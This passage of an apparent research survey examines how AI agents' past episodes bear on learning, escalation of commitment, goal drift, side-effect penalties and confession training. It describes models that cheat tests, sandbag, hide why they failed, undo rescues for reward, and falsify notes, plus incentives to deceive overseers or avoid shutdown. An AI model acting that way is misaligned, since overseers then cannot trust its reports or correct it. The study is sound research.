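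Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with ordinary training with the same optimisation algorithm and number of attempts per update. They tested both on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and Webshop (a simulated online shop). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
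| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the ordinary model on the first attempt and much better by the third, as we would expect if LaMer had learned to use early attempts to gather information. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many attempts the deployed agent will have. A customer who needs the right answer on the first attempt would be better off with the ordinary model on those two tasks.

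In a text-based simulation, LaMer also did better on two kinds of household task that it had not trained on. It completed 81.0 per cent of one kind, compared with 58.1 per cent for ordinary training, and 50.2 per cent of the other, compared with 36.0 per cent. The main drawback was that training took about twice as long, because attempts in a trial have to happen one after another.

The agent did not need a full record of its failures. Models that saw only their reflections completed 80.5 per cent of the Minesweeper tasks within three attempts, compared with 74.4 per cent for those that also saw the record and 69.5 per cent for those that saw only the record. On Sokoban, models that saw only the record completed 34.8 per cent, which is worse than ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues suspect that reflections help because they are shorter and more focused.

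A model trained in this way has an incentive to do well in later attempts as well as the current one, because the incentivised episode now covers the whole trial. A failed attempt adds nothing to the return and is useful only for what the model can learn from it.

### Carrying on with a failing project

A record of past episodes may also show how much an agent has already put into a project. Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing project because of earlier investments "escalation of commitment". It is closely related to honouring sunk costs, and language models might have learned it from text written by people.

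*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a classic experiment on people to test o4-mini, an OpenAI model. The model played a financial executive and had to invest $10 million in one of a company's two divisions. It then learned how that division had done over the next five years and had to split another $20 million between the two. In other trials, a predecessor had made the first investment. In the original experiment, people put the most money into the previously funded division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

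The table shows how much of the $20 million the model gave that division on average, in millions of dollars. Each figure comes from 500 trials.

| Who made the first investment | Division did well | Division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 14.41 | 4.65 |
| A predecessor | 14.19 | 5.18 |

The large difference between the columns is unsurprising, because a division's past results are evidence of its future results. The rows are a better test of whether the model was trying to justify its own decision. If it had been, it would have given more to a failing division it had chosen than to one it had not chosen, but it gave slightly less.

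Even in this comparison, the two conditions differ in more than who made the first decision. When the model had made the first investment, the instructions also said that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on good judgement. The model had also chosen the division itself, whereas the researchers picked the predecessor's division at random. Either difference could explain a gap of half a million dollars. The result is still evidence against a strong tendency to escalate in this setting.

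In a second study, the model advised an executive who had made the first investment. It never supported a plan to reinvest in a division that had done badly. But it supported only 5.6 per cent of plans to reinvest in a division that had done well, so it may have objected to something else about the plans.

Two further studies appear to show the opposite tendency. In one, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding what to do about a failing investment. Barkett and colleagues report that the pair escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials when they were equals, and in 46.2 per cent when one made the decision and the other only advised. However, the published figures are inconsistent. The average share of money given to the consumer products division is 46.2 per cent in one group and 99.2 per cent in the other, but 48.7 per cent overall. Since the groups were almost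 the same size, the overall figure should be about 73 per cent. It would be unwise to rely on this result until someone repeats the study.

In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while its rival was growing. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay, and owned stock options tied to the division. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the division an average of 69 per cent of a $50 million budget.

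Barkett and colleagues interpret this as escalation under pressure, but the stock options give the executive a financial interest in the division's future, as they would give a newcomer. The story combines a long history with present reasons to favour the division, and the study does not show how much each contributed. Researchers could find out by keeping the options, the debts and the threat to the executive's job the same, and changing only whether the executive had supported the division for twenty years or inherited it that morning.

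All four studies used one model and imaginary investments. They don't show how a newer model would treat a real project recorded in its own notes, such as code it had spent days on that no longer looks promising.

An agent can also carry on with an old goal after receiving a new one. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. *Technical Report* (2025) measures goal drift in language model agents using simulated stock trading, where some stocks serve the agent's assigned goal and others serve a competing goal. The agent's actions show drift if it buys stocks that serve the competing goal, or saves its money when it should be buying stocks that serve the assigned goal.

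The study also measures drift through inaction, in cases where the agent first pursues a different goal as a means to its main one. Suppose an agent's main goal is to invest in companies with low emissions, but it first has to raise money by buying the most profitable stocks. Once it has raised the money, it should sell any that do not fit the main goal. If it keeps them, the study counts this as drift through inaction.

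This is a useful measure because an agent that never buys another unsuitable stock could still fail to return to its main goal. But keeping the old stocks does not prove that the agent still values profit, since it may just tend to leave a portfolio as it is. A control could separate these explanations by giving the same portfolio and main goal to a new agent that has never pursued profit. If the new agent also keeps the stocks, the first agent's history is probably not the cause.

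### Undoing what the agent has done

An agent may damage things that its reward does not mention, such as a vase that stands between it and its destination. One way to discourage this is to subtract a penalty for changing the world, so that the reward becomes

r − βd(s, b)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state and b is a baseline state for comparison. The function d measures how far s is from b, and β sets the size of the penalty. Some versions of d count only losses, such as states that the agent can no longer reach, while others count every change.

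The choice of baseline affects what the agent does about its own past. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three:

- the starting state, which is how things were when the agent began
- inaction, which is how things would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began
- stepwise inaction, which is how things would be now if the agent had done nothing at the last step only.

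The starting state is a poor baseline for measuring an agent's effects when other people are also changing things. In one simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent's task is only to walk to another square. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state. With two of the three measures of change they tested, the agent therefore took the sushi off the belt.

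The inaction baseline avoids this problem because the customer would have eaten the sushi even without the agent. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains that such a baseline is meant to filter out results the agent did not cause. It only has to describe what would happen by default, whether or not that outcome is good.

But the inaction baseline can make an agent undo the good it has just done. In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase is moving along a belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an unbroken vase now counts as a departure from the baseline.

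Suppose the penalty is 1 for each step on which the vase is whole but would otherwise have been broken. If the agent leaves the vase safe for the remaining 18 steps, its total is 50 − 18 = 32. If it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break after two of those steps, its total is 50 − 2 = 48. The agent keeps the reward for the rescue even if it then undoes it. Researchers call this behaviour offsetting. In the simulation, it appeared with nearly every measure that penalised taking the vase off the belt.

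*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. After the rescue, the agent compares each new action with doing nothing at that moment. Doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent is not penalized further because the vase is whole. They measured change by how much an action affected the agent's ability to pursue 30 randomly generated goals. Their agent passed all five of their tests with the stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline and everything else unchanged, it put the vase back on the belt.

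The stepwise baseline needs an adjustment for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, doing nothing at the last step would not have saved it, so the agent would never receive a penalty for the damage. The usual solution is for the agent to predict, at each step, what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing more, and to compare that with what would happen if it did nothing from now on. It then receives the penalty for the broken vase when it puts the vase on the belt.

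Looking ahead creates a different problem, which *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) illustrates with an example. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Suppose the agent gains 50 points for shopping, and loses 10 for a broken vase and 1 for the time it takes to close the door. It loses the 10 points as soon as it opens the door, because the vase would break if it then did nothing. Closing the door does not restore them. The agent ends up with 40 points if it leaves the door open and 39 if it closes it, so it leaves the door open and the vase breaks.

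If d counts every change, closing the door is even worse for the agent. The vase would now break by default, so the agent gets a second penalty for saving it.

The table below compares what the three baselines encourage in these cases. The third column follows from the argument about the door, and the other two also reflect the simulations.

| Baseline | Customer's sushi | Vase the agent has rescued | Door the agent has opened |
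|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it away | Leaves it safe | Closes it |
| Inaction | Leaves it alone | Puts it back to break | Closes it |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves it alone | Leaves it safe | Leaves it open |

None of the baselines gives the right answer in all three cases. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) treats the difficulty as a trade-off, since penalizing an agent in advance for delayed effects removes its reason to prevent them later. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the last two cases by the purpose of the task. The agent opens the door only to go shopping, so it should close the door again. It rescues the vase to keep it from breaking, so it should leave the vase unbroken. Comparing two states of the world does not reveal the task's purpose.

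One proposal is to use the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harmful effects of the finished task. They add that many tasks have no single finished state to reward, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid shutdown. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved.

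Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the stepwise baseline would not penalise the agent for spilling coffee on the seats.

Each of these simulations covered a single episode. For an agent with a series of jobs, the designer also has to decide when the baseline starts. The maintenance agent, for example, broke a customer's configuration file yesterday. If the baseline resets each morning, it includes the broken file, and the agent has no reason to repair the file unless today's job requires it. If d counts every change, the repair would even count as a side effect.

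The designer could instead compare the present with a world in which the agent never started work for this customer. The broken file would then count against the agent until the agent fixed it. But every useful change from its earlier jobs, such as an updated billing program, would also count against it, so the agent would have a reason to reverse those changes once it had earned its reward. A longer memory makes the offsetting problem worse, because there is more finished work to undo.

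### Reporting what happened

An agent may remember something its developers would like to know, such as that it cheated to pass a test. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced an early method for training models to report such things. After a model answers, it receives a request for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists what a good answer should have achieved, states whether its own answer did so, and describes any uncertainties or conflicts.

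Another model judges the confession only for honesty. The confessing model keeps the reward its answer earned, even if it admits the reward was undeserved. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained.

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way for a model to earn the confession reward, though they accept that a model that fools the first judge may also fool the second. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests and cheating has a 50 per cent chance. The model then does better by cheating on the answer. But it can easily show how it cheated, and the second judge can easily check. Even if a false denial would fool that judge half the time, an honest confession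 earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words, and the judge often accepted this. During training, the judge got worse at noticing when answers broke the rule. The same weak judge graded the confessions, but their accuracy rose, eventually approaching 100 per cent. In one example, the model admitted that it had added the numbers without getting the word counts right.

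The method depends on the answer's reward staying fixed. Suppose a model has cheated and earned a reward of 1, and it earns another 1 if a judge accepts its report on whether it cheated. The judge accepts an honest confession 90 per cent of the time and a false denial 50 per cent of the time. If the model keeps the first reward whatever it reports, its expected total reward is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for confessing and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for denying. The first reward adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the model should confess.

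Now suppose developers use the confession to correct the first score. An admission reduces that score to 0, and so does a denial that the judge rejects. Honesty is worth 0.9, because the model keeps nothing from its answer. Denial is worth 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1, because half the time the model keeps the first reward and earns the second. The model now does better by lying, even though the judge is as good as before. This incentive grows with the reward the answer earned.

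This conflicts with revising scores after the fact. A developer who learns from a confession that an answer was bad will naturally want to stop rewarding it, but lowering the score may make later confessions less honest. Barak and colleagues leave the undeserved reward in place and accept that training still reinforces the cheating. They acknowledge that confessions report bad behaviour instead of preventing it.

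Their rule fixes the first score, which removes the incentive to protect it, but a model that sought reward beyond the present episode could still have a reason to lie. If a confession leads developers to repair a faulty test, later copies of the model can no longer exploit it. In the example above, honesty is worth 0.4 more than denial. If hiding the fault would earn later copies an extra 0.5 in total, a model that counted their reward as its own would hide it.

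Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training, using tests unlike those in training. After the training, a model that had behaved badly was more likely to name the behaviour and say that it had therefore failed an objective. Confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, because most were already correct.

After training, results got worse on one test, which was for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. It often admitted to giving wrong answers, but not to doing so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline. Still, these admissions leave out the most important part, which is why the model gave wrong answers.

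Confessions also work less well for honest mistakes, which the model may not have detected. And since a confession follows a fixed structure, it may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. The model's written reasoning can be more informative about these problems. In several tests, monitors were worse at detecting what had influenced a model's answer when they used its confession than when they used its reasoning. Barak and colleagues suggest using both.

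A confession differs from a reflection in LaMer, though both describe a finished attempt. Training rewards a reflection when the next attempt goes well, so it favours useful accounts over complete ones. A model that cheated successfully would have no failure to reflect on, since the trial would end there. An agent's notes to itself may therefore not show developers what it did.

### What each use needs from the past

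To learn, an agent needs its earlier episodes only as information, as the slot machine experiment suggests. That information is valuable even if the agent's objective covers only the present and future.

An agent deciding whether to continue a project usually needs to consider only the lasting effects of its past work. As with the opera ticket, earlier work can make it easier to go ahead now, regardless of how much effort it took. The agent's objective would need to depend on the past only if its designers wanted it to value finishing what it had started for its own sake.

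Undoing is different if the designer wants the agent to take responsibility for its own effects. Suppose two houses each have an open door, a strong wind and a vase. The agent opened one door, and the owner of the other house deliberately left its door open. If the agent should close only the door it opened, its objective has to depend on how each door came to be open. The inaction baseline does this by comparing each house with what would have happened without the agent. As with a running total, the designer can store the comparison in the present state, but the right action still depends on how the door came to be open.

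A designer could avoid referring to the past by telling the agent to protect every vase, no matter who endangered it. But this requires a list of everything worth protecting, and side-effect penalties are meant to make such a list unnecessary.

A reward for accurate reporting depends on what the model did earlier. Two answers may look identical and earn the same reward even though the model cheated on only one of them, and an accurate report has to be different in each case. The earlier answer's score, however, should not influence the report. An agent with a target total, by contrast, needs to know its past score but not how it earned it.

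These uses can also interfere with one another. If a penalty for damage relies on the agent's own notes about what it caused, an agent that opened a door could avoid the penalty by writing that someone else did, which would be easier than going back to close it. A designer who wants an agent to repair the damage it causes therefore needs a record of its actions that the agent cannot edit, such as a log kept by a separate system.
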